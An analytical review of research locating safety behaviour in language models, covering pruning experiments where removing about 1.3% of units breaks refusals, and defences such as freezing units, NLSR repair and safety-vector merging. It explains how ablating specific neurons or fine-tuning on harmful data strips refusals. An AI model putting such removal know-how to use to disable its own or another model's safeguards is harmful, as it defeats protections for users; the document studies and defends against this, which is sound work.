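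The score for each unit comes from research on making models smaller. An, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, wanted to delete whole rows and columns of weights without retraining the model afterwards. They noticed that many channels in LLaMA models hardly vary from one input to the next. A channel like that is easy to replace, because a fixed number equal to its average does nearly the same job. Their score for a unit j is

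I_j = [1/(N − 1)] · Σ (x_nj − x̄_j)² · ‖B_j‖²

where x_nj is the unit's activation on example n, x̄_j is its average over all N examples, and ‖B_j‖² is the sum of the squares of the weights that lead out of it. The first part is the variance of the activation. The second part measures how strongly the unit can affect what comes after it. A unit scores high if it varies a lot and its variation has a large effect downstream.

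Li and Kim compute this score on the safety data, giving I_S, and again on the utility data, giving I_U. Raw scores differ greatly between layers, so a single ranking of the raw numbers would mostly pick out the layers with large ones. To prevent this they standardise within each layer, as An and colleagues do: from each score they subtract the layer's average, and they divide the result by the layer's standard deviation. Then they sort the units in two ways:

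- The units with the smallest I_S + I_U matter little on either dataset and are candidates for the redundant group.
- The difference I_S − I_U separates the units that matter mainly on the safety data from those that matter mainly on the utility data.

Whatever remains in the middle is the complex group.

### An example with three units

Suppose that a layer has only three units, A, B and C, and that each dataset has three examples. (The numbers are invented.)

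| Unit | Activations, safety data | Activations, utility data | ‖B_j‖² | I_S | I_U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 3, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 2, 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| C | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the safety data, A has an average activation of 3. The squared deviations are 9, 0 and 9, so the variance is 18/2 = 9, and multiplying by 2 gives a score of 18. The average safety score in this layer is 7.7 and the standard deviation is 7.4, so A's standardised score is (18 − 7.7)/7.4, or about 1.4. Doing the same for the rest gives:

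| Unit | Standardised I_S | Standardised I_U | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| B | −0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | −1.9 |
| C | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.7 | −0.1 |

C is redundant because it has by far the smallest sum. A is safety-critical because its difference is larger than B's, and B is utility-critical. A unit with high scores on both datasets would be complex, because its sum would be large and its difference near zero.

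Li and Kim describe the second step backwards in their main text. They write that the largest values of I_S − I_U identify the utility units and the smallest the safety units, which would make B the safety-critical unit here. In the appendix, they take the units ranked highest by safety minus utility as the safety units. The appendix must be right, because removing the group they call safety-critical destroys refusals.

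C also shows a gap in the method. It has the highest average activity of the three units and counts as redundant only because that activity is steady. Removing it subtracts about five times its outgoing weights from what the next step receives on every input. An and colleagues compensate by adding the average contribution back as a constant. With that correction, they removed 20% of the original LLaMA-7B, and its perplexity rose only from 12.62 to 14.62. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. At 12.62, the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among about 12.62 equally likely tokens.) Li and Kim adopt the score but don't mention the correction. Without it, removing a low-scoring unit may do harm.

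The scores can also miss a unit that detects harm, because the safety data contains only harmful requests. A unit with an activation of 8 on all of them and 0 on every harmless instruction would be an ideal harm detector, but it doesn't vary within either dataset, so both of its scores are zero and it is placed in the redundant group. Real units are rarely so constant, and few are likely to be missed this way. Still, the safety score measures how much a unit varies among harmful requests, when the goal is to learn how differently it behaves on harmful and harmless ones.

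### What happened when units were removed

The scores only rank the units. To set the cut-off for each group, Li and Kim removed different shares of units from the ends of the rankings and tested what was left of the model. Removing units tests what they do, much as a biologist disables a gene to see which function fails.

They measured safety on the 100 AdvBench requests they had set aside, with and without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). They measured ordinary ability with perplexity and the same six tests that Wei and colleagues used, which cover common sense, school science, reading and simple inference.

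| Group removed | Share of units | Mean accuracy | Perplexity | Attack success, with system prompt | Attack success, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7B-Chat** | | | | | |
| None | 0% | 58.3% | 6.49 | 3% | 18% |
| Safety-critical | 1.3% | 56.9% | 6.76 | 19% | 84% |
| Utility-critical | 13.3% | 42.7% | 180.2 | 23% | 48% |
| Redundant | 14.8% | 55.5% | 8.32 | 6% | 19% |
| **Llama-3-8B-Instruct** | | | | | |
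| None | 0% | 61.2% | 7.74 | 2% | 29% |
| Safety-critical | 1.4% | 57.6% | 9.06 | 80% | 93% |
| Utility-critical | 6.8% | 44.4% | 269.2 | 16% | 24% |
| Redundant | 6.6% | 60.8% | 8.52 | 1% | 24% |

The complex units are the remainder, about 70.6% of Llama 2 and 85.2% of Llama 3.

Without a system prompt, removing 1.3% of the units from Llama-2-7B-Chat raised the attack success rate from 18% to 84% but lowered mean accuracy by only 1.3 points. The accuracy figures for individual tests are all multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 questions per test, or 1,200 altogether. On that assumption, the model lost a net 16 correct answers, which could easily be chance. Llama 3 lost a net 43, unevenly across tests, with accuracy falling six points on the science questions and rising two on the yes-or-no reading questions. Li and Kim call these units "exclusive" to safety in the paper but soften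 this to "exclusively (relatively)" on their project page, which fits the Llama 3 result better.

The redundant group serves as a control. Removing the redundant units from Llama 2 barely affected its refusals, even though they outnumber the safety-critical units by more than ten to one, so the safety-critical result isn't just what happens to any damaged model. The small effect also suggests that few important harm detectors were classed as redundant in the way described above. Removing a random 1.3% of units would be a stricter control, because the redundant ones were chosen for doing little.

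The results for the utility-critical group are harder to interpret. A perplexity of 180 or 269 means that the model has largely lost the ability to predict English text, and an accuracy of 43% or 44% is not far above guessing. In Llama 2, the attack success rate without a system prompt also rose, to 48%, but if responses were judged by searching for refusal phrases, as in Wei and colleagues' study, gibberish would count as a successful attack. In Llama 3, the rate fell slightly, from 29% to 24%, so a model that could hardly predict text still produced what counted as a refusal about three times out of four. Together with the safety-critical row, this comes close to showing that each ability can fail without the other. Testing harmless requests would have made the case stronger here too.

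### How much depends on the system prompt

The 84% figure applies only without a system prompt. With a system prompt, Llama 2 had an attack success rate of 19% after its safety-critical units were removed, so it still refused 81 of the 100 requests. Meta's standard system prompt for Llama 2 tells the model not to give harmful answers. If Li and Kim used that prompt, the model could still follow an instruction to be safe and had mainly lost its tendency to refuse without one. Llama 3's attack success rate rose from 2% to 80% even with the system prompt. Its safety therefore depended more on the units labelled "critical" than Llama 2's did when a system prompt was present, although the two groups of units are almost the same size.

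The paper's averages hide this difference. For Llama 2, the printed average attack success rate after removal of the safety-critical units is 66.0%, but the mean of 19% and 84% is 51.5%. The other Llama 2 averages are off too:

| Group removed from Llama 2 | Printed average | Mean of the two columns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 10.5% |
| Safety-critical | 66.0% | 51.5% |
| Utility-critical | 28.3% | 35.5% |
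| Redundant | 14.6% | 12.5% |

The printed rise is 56 points, but the rise calculated from the two columns shown is 41 points. The Llama 3 averages are correct. The Llama 2 averages may include a third test that the table leaves out, but using the separate columns is safer.

Wei and colleagues used a system prompt when they tested direct requests, so the comparable figure from Li and Kim is 19%, at an accuracy of 56.9%. This is close to the earlier result of 21%, at an accuracy of 55%, from removing 0.94% of single weights. Removing whole units gave about the same balance between lost safety and lost ability, which is somewhat impressive given how much coarser units are than single weights.

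This evidence gives less support to the project page's broader conclusion that the "atomic functional unit" of safety is at the neuron level. Removing six ranks per matrix, also with a system prompt, raised the rate to 71% with no loss of accuracy. By these numbers, directions that run across many neurons isolate refusals more cleanly than neurons do. The experiments differ in other ways, and one model is not enough to settle the matter, but the results give no reason to think that neurons are the natural level.

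### What the 1.3% means

The size of each group depends on where Li and Kim set the cut-offs. The scores run continuously, with no gap separating safety-critical units from the rest. A higher cut-off would have included more units and done more damage to both safety and ability, as it did in the earlier study. Li and Kim also appear to have chosen the cut-offs using the same kind of measurements that they report, which tends to make results look better than they are. The choice of cut-offs also affects comparisons between models. Llama 2 seems to have twice as large a share of redundant units as Llama 3, but part of that difference may reflect how many units the researchers were willing to remove.

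Other researchers have found shares of a similar size. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), which proposes a way to spread safety over more of a model, reports that numerous studies have found that removing 1% to 5% of neurons can badly weaken safety with little effect on general ability. Some of these studies located the neurons in quite different ways, such as with classifiers trained on activations. The 1.3% figure may be somewhat arbitrary, but the finding that a small share is enough to break refusals doesn't seem to depend on one scoring formula.

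The complex units are the least understood group and by far the largest. They have no row in the results because they are what remains after the other three groups are identified, and removing 70% of a model would reveal nothing about safety. But refusals presumably need many of them, since a model has to process a request before it can decline it. Li and Kim describe the complex units as supplying general knowledge that both kinds of task require.

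The experiment can therefore show that refusals need the 1.3%, at least without a system prompt, but not that the 1.3% is enough to produce them. Li and Kim's wording, "relying on (not constructed by)", is consistent with this limit, and they describe their hypothesis as only partly validated. A test of the stronger claim would copy the weights of the safety-critical units from the chat model into a version that has had instruction training but no safety training, change nothing else, and check whether that version starts to refuse.

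## Freezing safety-critical units during fine-tuning

If refusals depend on a small share of units, a developer could protect those units while a customer fine-tunes the model. Li and Kim base their version of this remedy on the argument that fine-tuning on a new dataset weakens refusals by reassigning units from safety to the new task.

### Where the safety-critical units went

Li and Kim fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the harmless Dolly dataset and compared each unit's group before and after. These are the movements that matter most for their explanation, as shares of all the model's units:

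| Group before | Group after | Share of all units |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical | Safety-critical | 0.44% |
| Safety-critical | Complex | 0.85% |
| Safety-critical | Utility-critical | 0% |
| Complex | Utility-critical | 1.32% |
| Utility-critical | Complex | 1.12% |

By this measure, about two thirds of the safety-critical units changed roles. Nearly all of these became complex units, which contribute to both safety and ordinary tasks, and none became utility-critical. "Reassigned" seems too strong a word for units that still contribute to safety.

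The complex group, which makes up about 70% of the model, lost very few units to the new task on balance. Almost as many units moved from utility-critical to complex as moved the other way, leaving a net loss of 0.20 percentage points, or roughly a thousand of the model's 483,000 units.

Some units would probably have changed category even without fine-tuning, since a very small change in score can move a unit across a nearby cut-off. Scoring the original chat model again on a fresh sample of prompts would show how many units to expect to change category from noise alone.

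A change of group also doesn't imply that a unit has stopped supporting refusals. In the earlier example with three units, unit A was safety-critical because it had a standardised score of 1.4 on the safety data and −0.6 on the utility data. Suppose that fine-tuning raises only the utility score, to 1.4. The difference between the scores falls from 2.0 to 0, so A becomes a complex unit even though its safety score hasn't changed. The matrix therefore shows that these units changed during fine-tuning, but not that the change caused the loss of safety.

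### What freezing holds still

Freezing itself is simple. Li and Kim choose the units to protect in the finished chat model, then fine-tune it as usual while keeping those units' weights fixed. In its simplest form, a training step changes a weight w by

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss on the training examples and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Freezing adds a mask m:

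w ← w − η · m · ∂L/∂w

The mask is 0 for every weight that leads into or out of a frozen unit and 1 for all other weights. Running the fine-tuned model takes no extra computation.

However, freezing a unit's weights does not guarantee that its behaviour stays the same. In Li and Kim's simplified notation, a unit adds b σ(a · x) to the output of its block, where x is the input and a and b are the unit's incoming and outgoing weights. Freezing fixes a and b, but x can still change because it comes from earlier blocks, where fine-tuning updates other units.

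In another invented example, a unit has a = (1, −1) and a function σ that turns negative numbers into zero. Before fine-tuning, a harmful request reaches the unit as x = (3, 1), so its activation is 2. If changes in earlier blocks shift this input to (1.5, 1.8), a · x becomes −0.3 and the activation drops to 0. The unit no longer responds to the request, although its weights haven't changed. Later blocks can also learn to cancel a frozen unit's output or stop using it.

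Something similar may happen in safety training. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), a study of safety neurons, cites evidence that training on preferred answers leaves the weights of many toxicity-related neurons largely unchanged and mainly suppresses their activations. Training could presumably suppress a protective neuron in the same way, by changing weights elsewhere in the model.

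This is a reason to freeze neighbouring units too, so that the inputs to the safety-critical units change less. Li and Kim tested two settings on Llama 2. The smaller one froze all the safety-critical units plus complex units making up 6% of the model, for a total of about 7% of its units. The larger one froze all the safety-critical and complex units, or about 72%. Safety-critical units were less than a fifth of the frozen units in the smaller setting and less than 2% in the larger one. The results below are therefore not evidence that freezing the safety-critical units alone, 1.3% of the model, is enough.

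### How much safety freezing preserved

Li and Kim doubled the number of training epochs, or passes through the training data. Freezing reduced the loss of safety but did not prevent it:

| Model and fine-tuning data | Test | No freezing | Smaller setting | Larger setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Alpaca | HEx-PHI | 18.4% | 12.12% | 7.88% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | AdvBench | 50.58% | 42.6% | 28.27% |

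Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 gave unsafe answers to 8 of the 330 HEx-PHI requests, an attack success rate of 2.42% with Llama Guard as the judge. Fine-tuning on Alpaca added 16 points, bringing the number of unsafe answers to about 61. The smaller freezing setting prevented about 6 of those points, leaving about 40 unsafe answers, and the larger one prevented about 10.5, leaving about 26.

For Llama 3, Li and Kim froze units only in the first 12 of its 32 blocks. Even the larger setting therefore left well over half of the model free to change, but it still lowered the rate of compliance with blatantly harmful requests by 22 points, to 28%. A model with that rate is hardly safe, and with the smaller setting the rate was more than 40%.

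They also tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which complied with many harmful requests even before fine-tuning. Freezing can at best keep a model as safe as it originally was, so it can't strengthen weak refusals.

The benefit of freezing levelled off beyond about 9% of complex units. If that applies to the cases in the table, freezing only slightly more than in the smaller setting should close most of the gap between the two. That would help customers, because freezing 72% of a model leaves much less of it to learn their task. Li and Kim report that models with frozen units can still adapt to new tasks. Their finding also matters for interpreting the safety results, since a model that has learned less from fine-tuning would be expected to lose less of its safety.

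### How far to trust the results

The HEx-PHI result is more convincing than the AdvBench one. The Llama 3 percentages again suggest a test on all 520 AdvBench requests, most of which were also used to choose the units. Reusing requests is less serious than training on them, but it could still favour the frozen models.

Chance is probably a larger concern. The 26-point difference that Cao and colleagues saw between random seeds was an extreme case, but every improvement in the table is smaller. It is somewhat reassuring that the larger setting beat the smaller one on both models, and that both settings beat ordinary fine-tuning. Estimating the size of the effect with any confidence would require several runs of each setting.

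The figures also don't show how much of the effect depends on freezing the right units. Freezing any 72% of a model limits how much fine-tuning can change it, and freezing any 7% does so to a lesser extent. Li and Kim's model should therefore be compared with one that has the same number of randomly chosen units frozen. Only the difference between the two would be due to identifying the safety-critical units.

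The fine-tuning data in these experiments are benign, which makes the task easier in one respect, because any damage to refusals is only a side effect. With harmful examples, complying lowers the loss, so training directly favors any change that makes the model more compliant, including changes that bypass the frozen units. Success on Alpaca and Dolly therefore doesn't show that freezing would withstand the ten harmful examples that undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Freezing also depends on whoever runs the training. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can impose it on customers, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out.

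Li and Kim's results don't necessarily contradict Wei and colleagues' finding that freezing individual weights failed, because the fine-tuning in Wei and colleagues' experiment did far more damage. Freezing may help only against mild fine-tuning.

### Does light fine-tuning do the same job?

If the benefit comes from changing less of the model, a cheaper method that changes little might be just as good. Li and Kim therefore compared freezing with LoRA and other light fine-tuning methods. The weights that LoRA adds to a matrix W take the form of two thin matrices, multiplied together:

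W + UV

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the added product has rank 8, U and V together contain 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million numbers in W.

LoRA freezes all of the model's original weights, but it did not protect refusals in Cao and colleagues' runs on Alpaca. This is because the model computes with the sum W + UV, where W is a frozen weight matrix and UV is the trained product added to it. The added product can change the effective weights of every unit in the matrix, including the safety-critical ones. Training only a small number of parameters therefore does not keep particular units fixed.

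### Safety neurons found by switching them off

Other researchers have looked for the parts to protect with quite different methods. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, measured what happens when a neuron is switched off. (They are not the Zhao and colleagues who separated harmfulness from refusal.) They define a neuron as a single row or column of a weight matrix, which is smaller than Li and Kim's units. For a harmful request x, a neuron's importance is

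‖h′(x) − h(x)‖

where h(x) is the layer's normal output and h′(x) is its output with the neuron's weights set to zero. A neuron counts as a safety neuron if this change exceeds a threshold for every harmful request in the sample.

This method needs no example refusals, and it can detect a neuron that is steadily active on every harmful request, which Li and Kim's score would miss. But the definition doesn't exclude neurons that matter just as much for harmless requests, so it could easily select parts that the model needs for everything.

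That turned out to be a smaller problem than one might expect. Zhao and colleagues switched off about 0.5% of the neurons in three chat models, and the same number of random neurons as a control. Harm here is the average attack success rate on three sets of harmful requests, and ability is the average accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K:

| Model | Harm: intact | Random neurons off | Safety neurons off | Ability: intact | Random neurons off | Safety neurons off |
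|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4.2% | 6.0% | 87.2% | 36.5% | 35.6% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 19.0% | 21.9% | 82.8% | 70.6% | 68.4% | 67.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 36.7% | 38.6% | 86.5% | 51.4% | 51.5% | 50.3% |

This experiment is stronger than the corresponding one by Li and Kim because it has a random control and uses GSM8K, which requires coherent solutions to maths problems, so a model reduced to gibberish would fail. However, the judge was still a keyword search, and the neurons aren't purely for safety. Llama 2's GSM8K score fell from 24.8% to 21.9% without them, slightly below the 22.7% it achieved without the random neurons.

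In Llama 2, 77% of the safety neurons were in the attention part of the blocks. Switching off the safety neurons in the first 10 layers was enough to break refusals almost completely in Llama 2 and Mistral, while in Llama 3 it took the first 16. This suggests that freezing the early blocks is sensible, but that the 12 blocks Li and Kim froze in Llama 3 may have been slightly too few.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the search for safety neurons in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese, and the neurons for any two languages typically overlapped by less than 30%. Li and Kim chose their units using English requests. If these units are as language-specific, freezing them might preserve refusals in English while fine-tuning erodes refusals in Thai.

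At least one attempt to confirm the safety neurons failed. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* reports that neurons found by switching off parts of a model, including those found by Zhao and colleagues, were "not effective" in its own verification. That study tests neurons by transferring their activations from a safety-trained model to one without that training. Both results may be right, because a neuron might be necessary for refusals in one model but unable to produce them in another.

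### Strengthening safety neurons before fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues also use the safety neurons they identified to protect a model, but they train these neurons instead of freezing them. Their basic method, SN-Tune, updates only the safety neurons, using 50 examples of refusals. On Mistral, the attack success rate for direct harmful requests fell from 36% to 0%, with no loss on the ability tests.

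Ordinary fine-tuning then undid most of this. The researchers suspected an overlap between safety neurons and "foundation neurons", which they found by running the same search on Wikipedia text. A new task would alter the foundation neurons and damage safety wherever the two coincide. In a second method, RSN-Tune, they trained only the safety neurons that are not foundation neurons. Then they fine-tuned the whole model on GSM8K:

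| Treatment | Llama 2: maths | Llama 2: attack success | Mistral: maths | Mistral: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, no fine-tuning | 16.8% | 0% | 43.7% | 36% |
| Fine-tuning only | 26.5% | 41% | 63.4% | 79% |
| SN-Tune, then fine-tuning | 27.2% | 38% | 61.8% | 72% |
| RSN-Tune, then fine-tuning | 26.2% | 26% | 63.2% | 41% |

RSN-Tune kept nearly all the benefit of fine-tuning for mathematics and prevented a good part of the harm. Mistral's final rate of 41% is close to its original 36%, but this comparison understates the safety lost during fine-tuning, because RSN-Tune adds safety training before the fine-tuning starts. Zhao and colleagues blame the remaining loss on a shortage of safety neurons that don't overlap with foundation neurons. This agrees with *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, which found a large overlap between safety and helpfulness neurons. It also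 helps explain why Li and Kim needed to freeze complex units.

Li and Kim included these safety neurons in their comparisons, at 0.4% and 6.3%. They had to adapt the method because RSN-Tune strengthens neurons in advance and leaves them free to change during the task. Their comparison therefore tests which neurons are better to freeze, not RSN-Tune as its inventors use it.

### Freezing whole layers

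*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* proposes freezing a much coarser unit, a few consecutive layers in the middle of the model that are crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. The researchers first look at how the vectors passing through the layers change for different kinds of request. They then find the exact boundaries by scaling the weights of candidate layers and using the model's tendency to refuse harmless requests as a signal. They report that freezing these layers while fine-tuning the rest preserves much of the model's safety without hurting its performance.

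Li and Kim also compare their method with this one. In their version of it, the safety layers are blocks 6 to 14, which contain 28.1% of the parameters. That is about four times the share frozen in Li and Kim's smaller setting, and it includes every unit in those blocks, whatever the unit does. Freezing a whole block has an advantage over freezing scattered units, because nothing inside the block can change to work around its safety-critical parts. But the block's input can still drift, because blocks 1 to 5 keep learning. Freezing the token embedding layer and all of the first 14 blocks would prevent this drift, but it would also fix almost half of the model.

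### Repairing the model afterwards

Instead of protecting weights during fine-tuning, one can restore them afterwards. *NLSR*, by Yi, Zheng and colleagues, describes such a method, motivated partly by Wei and colleagues' evidence that freezing is inadequate. They work with LoRA, so they repair the weights of the added matrices.

The first step is to make a reference model that is safer than the original. Let W₀ be the LoRA weights after training on examples of safe answers, and Wₐ the weights after further training on preferences between safer and less safe answers. Yi and colleagues continue in the same direction:

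Wₑ = (1 + β)Wₐ − βW₀

With the default of β = 0.9, a weight that went from 0.2 to 0.3 in the preference training becomes 0.39 in the reference model. The method then finds which positions in these matrices matter most for safe responses, and by default keeps the top 20%. The paper calls these positions neurons, although they are closer to single weights.

After a customer fine-tunes the original model, the method compares its safety-critical weights with the reference weights, layer by layer. Layers with low similarity are more likely to be selected for repair because they are the most likely to be damaged. In each selected layer, the method replaces the safety-critical weights with the reference values and leaves the other fine-tuned weights unchanged. This requires no further training.

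Yi and colleagues tested the repair under harsher conditions than Li and Kim's. They fine-tuned a safety-trained version of Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples of a simple task, judging whether film reviews are positive, and replaced some of the examples with harmful ones. The harmfulness score is the share of answers that an automatic judge found unsafe:

| Harmful share of the data | No repair | SafeLoRA | NLSR |
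|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34.2% | 37.5% | 8.1% |
| 5% | 56.6% | 52.1% | 20.4% |
| 10% | 67.9% | 57.4% | 27.6% |
| 20% | 72.9% | 59.0% | 30.5% |
| 30% | 73.8% | 59.3% | 27.3% |

NLSR did far better than SafeLoRA, an earlier method that corrects whole layers of the LoRA update. Accuracy on the film reviews did not fall, averaging 95.1% with the repair and 94.8% without it. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, the repair also lowered the score from 76.1% to 23.3% when a tenth of the data was harmful. The size of the drop depended heavily on how the model had first learned to refuse. For a model trained only on examples of safe answers, without preferences, the score fell only from 53.3% to 46.6%.

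Yi and colleagues also tested replacing randomly chosen weights, a control that matters for Li and Kim's method too. With 5% harmful data, random replacement lowered the harmfulness score from 56.6% to 46.1%. Choosing the weights with the scoring formula from Wei and colleagues' study of single weights lowered it to 30.1%, and Yi and colleagues' own selection method lowered it to 20.4%. Finding the right weights clearly helps, but random replacement achieved more than a quarter of the total improvement, so some of the benefit of any such method probably comes from undoing part of the fine-tuning.

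Another comparison comes close to a test of the reassignment explanation. The researchers repeated the repair without the first step, so that the replacement weights came from the original model and not from the safer reference. If fine-tuning weakens refusals by altering safety-critical weights, putting back the old values should restore most of the safety. It restored rather little:

| Fine-tuning task | No repair | Original weights restored | Weights from the safer reference |
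|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news articles | 55.7% | 44.4% | 29.9% |
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 53.2% | 41.5% | 25.1% |

Restoring the original values lowered the harm score by 11 or 12 points, and the extra strength of the reference weights lowered it by about another 15. (The paper's main comparison gives even lower scores for the full method, 19.7% and 15.4%, under what appear to be the same settings.) The repair skips some layers, so the restoration is incomplete, but the result is consistent with the modest benefits of freezing in Li and Kim's experiments. Once the rest of the model has changed, the original safety weights no longer have the same effect, and stronger ones are needed to compensate.

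### Repair without choosing units

Some methods do without critical units altogether. Ao, Dong and colleagues, in *Safe Pruning LoRA*, delete the LoRA update from any layer where it seems to have moved the model away from safety. For each layer they first compute

M = θ_chat − θ_base

the difference between the weights of a finished chat model and those of its base model. They then project the LoRA update onto the directions that M spans. If the update is far from its own projection, it has moved the layer in directions that alignment did not use, and they remove it. The layer goes back to its state in the chat model.

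The procedure needs no safety data or training, but M contains everything that separates a chat model from its base model, including how to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A large distance from M may therefore indicate either a new skill or a loss of safety. Ao and colleagues tested the method on models fine-tuned only on harmless data and on models fine-tuned on mixtures, such as 1,000 ordinary examples with 100 harmful ones. They report that it outperformed earlier techniques, including SafeLoRA.

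*ENCHTABLE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds safety back to a fine-tuned model instead of removing what damaged it. The method extracts a "safety vector", a set of weight changes that represents safety training, and merges it into the fine-tuned model, scaling it to limit interference with the new task. This requires the original pretrained model and a safety-trained model of the same architecture, but not the customer's data or any record of the fine-tuning.

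Wu and colleagues found that the share of unsafe responses after fine-tuning varied widely by task, from 80.2% for a model specialised in code to 47.1% for one specialised in mathematics and 8.3% for a medical one. The mathematics figure, like the 41% that Zhao and colleagues found for Llama 2, is further evidence against treating maths problems as safe data for fine-tuning. An older method that adds a safety vector more directly reduced the code model's rate to 2.0% but raised the medical model's to 23.3%, so a crude repair can make a model less safe. With their own method, Wu and colleagues report 4.6% for the code model and a rate as low as 0.2% in medical question answering.

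A developer can also filter the training data before fine-tuning begins. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) uses the layers most sensitive to safety to find harmless-looking examples whose internal representations contain features that weaken safety. Removing those examples reduces the damage from fine-tuning. Training can then change any of the model's weights, but the developer has to see the customer's data and discard part of it.

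## Training only redundant units to lower the alignment tax

Besides freezing safety-critical units to protect refusals from later training, Li and Kim propose a technique meant to protect a model's ordinary abilities from alignment training. If a pretrained model has units that do very little, a developer could train only those units during alignment and freeze the rest to preserve the abilities stored there. Li and Kim call the spare units an "alignment budget", which their project page, *Superficial SA Hypothesis*, puts at 20% of the model's units.

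In their simplified notation, the output of a block is a sum with one term per unit, which splits into two parts:

f(x) = Σ_frozen b_j σ(a_j · x) + Σ_redundant b_j σ(a_j · x)

Training changes only the weights in the second sum. Under the scoring method described earlier, a redundant unit contributes nearly the same amount for every input, so training it for a new purpose should overwrite little of what the model has already learned.

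In a hypothetical example, a redundant unit adds about 5 to one number in its block's output on every input. If alignment training makes it add 9 on harmful requests and still 5 on everything else, later blocks can use the difference to start a refusal, and maths problems are unaffected. But if the unit also adds 9 on some maths problems, later blocks receive unfamiliar inputs, and the model may get those problems wrong even though most of its weights haven't changed. Training only redundant units therefore makes a loss of ability less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

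### Where the tax might come from

Li and Kim explain the alignment tax by comparing the pretrained Llama-2-7B with its chat version. Most of the units that serve safety in the chat model were utility units in the pretrained one, meaning they mattered for ordinary tasks. On this account, alignment repurposes these units, and the tax is the loss of the ability they used to support.

The comparison can't show this, because Li and Kim sorted the pretrained model's units into only two groups, utility and redundant, and the chat model's into four. If a unit helps with arithmetic before and after alignment but also comes to support refusals, its label changes from utility to complex even though the model has lost no arithmetic ability. Finding that most of these units used to be utility units is also weak evidence, because a random group could give a similar result. About 15% of the chat model's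 units are redundant. If the pretrained model has a similar share, about 85% of its units are utility units, and a group picked at random would have about the same percentage. The paper's main figure and appendix also give different percentages for the comparison, so the exact shares are uncertain.

Two labels may be too few to describe the units of a pretrained model. *SafeEvo* (2026), which proposes another safety training method, first extracts a "refusal circuit", a set of neurons involved in refusing, from models that have not yet had alignment training. If pretrained models already contain such neurons, some units that serve safety in the chat model may have had a related role before alignment training.

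It is also unclear how large the tax was, if there was one. Meta trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to be helpful as well as safe, so the changes in its units reflect both kinds of training. Chen and colleagues found that the chat model did far better on GSM8K than the pretrained one, which is the opposite of a tax. A better test would start with a pair of models in which safety training had clearly lowered some score, restore the original weights of the reassigned units, and check whether the score recovers.

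### The experiment with redundant units

Li and Kim tested the alignment budget on LLaMA-7B, the predecessor of Llama-2-7B. They picked the 20% of its units that scored as most redundant, trained these on Alpaca and froze everything else. They also doubled the number of epochs. The table compares the result with the pretrained model and with a model in which they trained all the units. Higher scores are better on all three tests:

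| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained LLaMA-7B | 9.24% | 32.2% | 1.32 |
| All units trained | 8.8% | 37.8% | 2.83 |
| Only redundant units trained | 13.4% | 33.7% | 3.5 |

Full training lowered only the GSM8K score, by 0.44 points. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the model went from about 122 correct answers to about 116. With scores this low, the choice of test problems gives each score a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the drop could easily be chance. Full training raised the MMLU and MT-Bench scores, so the tax on those two benchmarks was negative. The experiment was supposed to show that training only redundant units lowers the alignment tax, but full training caused hardly any tax in the first place.

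The 13.4% score, or about 177 correct answers, is more striking. Avoiding a tax can at best preserve a model's original score, but this model solved about 55 more problems than the pretrained one. Training the redundant units must therefore have added something, perhaps the habit of working through a question and stating an answer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that a very small program can have a large effect on a pretrained model's maths score. The fully trained model presumably could have learned the same habit from the same data. It may also have lost some mathematical ability, cancelling out the gain, which would fit Li and Kim's account fairly well. Its training run may also have been unlucky. Repeating both kinds of training with several random seeds would help to distinguish these explanations.

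On MMLU, however, full training did better, adding 5.6 points compared with 1.5 for restricted training. The restricted model is 4.6 points ahead on GSM8K and 4.1 points behind on MMLU, so these two tests don't show that either method is better overall.

The MT-Bench results support the idea best. Alpaca is meant to train the helpfulness that this test measures, and the restricted model scored higher than the fully trained one. Both scores are low on a scale from 1 to 10, and they cover only the first of the test's two turns. Still, training a fifth of the units seems to be enough for a model to learn to follow instructions about as well as it can from this dataset.

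It is unclear how much of this benefit depends on the units being redundant. The 20% of units chosen are only relatively redundant. When An and colleagues used the same kind of score to delete 20% of this same model, it became somewhat worse at predicting text, even with their correction. The comparison also needs a model in which only a random 20% of units are trained. If that model did equally well, the benefit would come from training less of the model, and there would be no need to identify redundant units.

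### From following instructions to refusing

The table has no safety score. Alpaca, a dataset for general instruction following, is one of the harmless datasets that weakened refusals when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned finished chat models on them. LLaMA-7B had no refusal training to weaken, and the experiment did not teach it to refuse.

Li and Kim expect the result to carry over because they hypothesize that refusing is a simpler task than general alignment. If a fifth of the units can learn general alignment, they should also be able to learn to refuse.

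This argument is reasonable as far as capacity is concerned. Chen and colleagues produced refusals of blatantly harmful requests by changing only the output layer, so the change needed can be small. But a redundant unit also has to receive a signal that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and it is redundant partly because it responds so little to differences between inputs. Training can change its incoming weights, but this may take longer than adjusting a unit that already responds to harmful requests.

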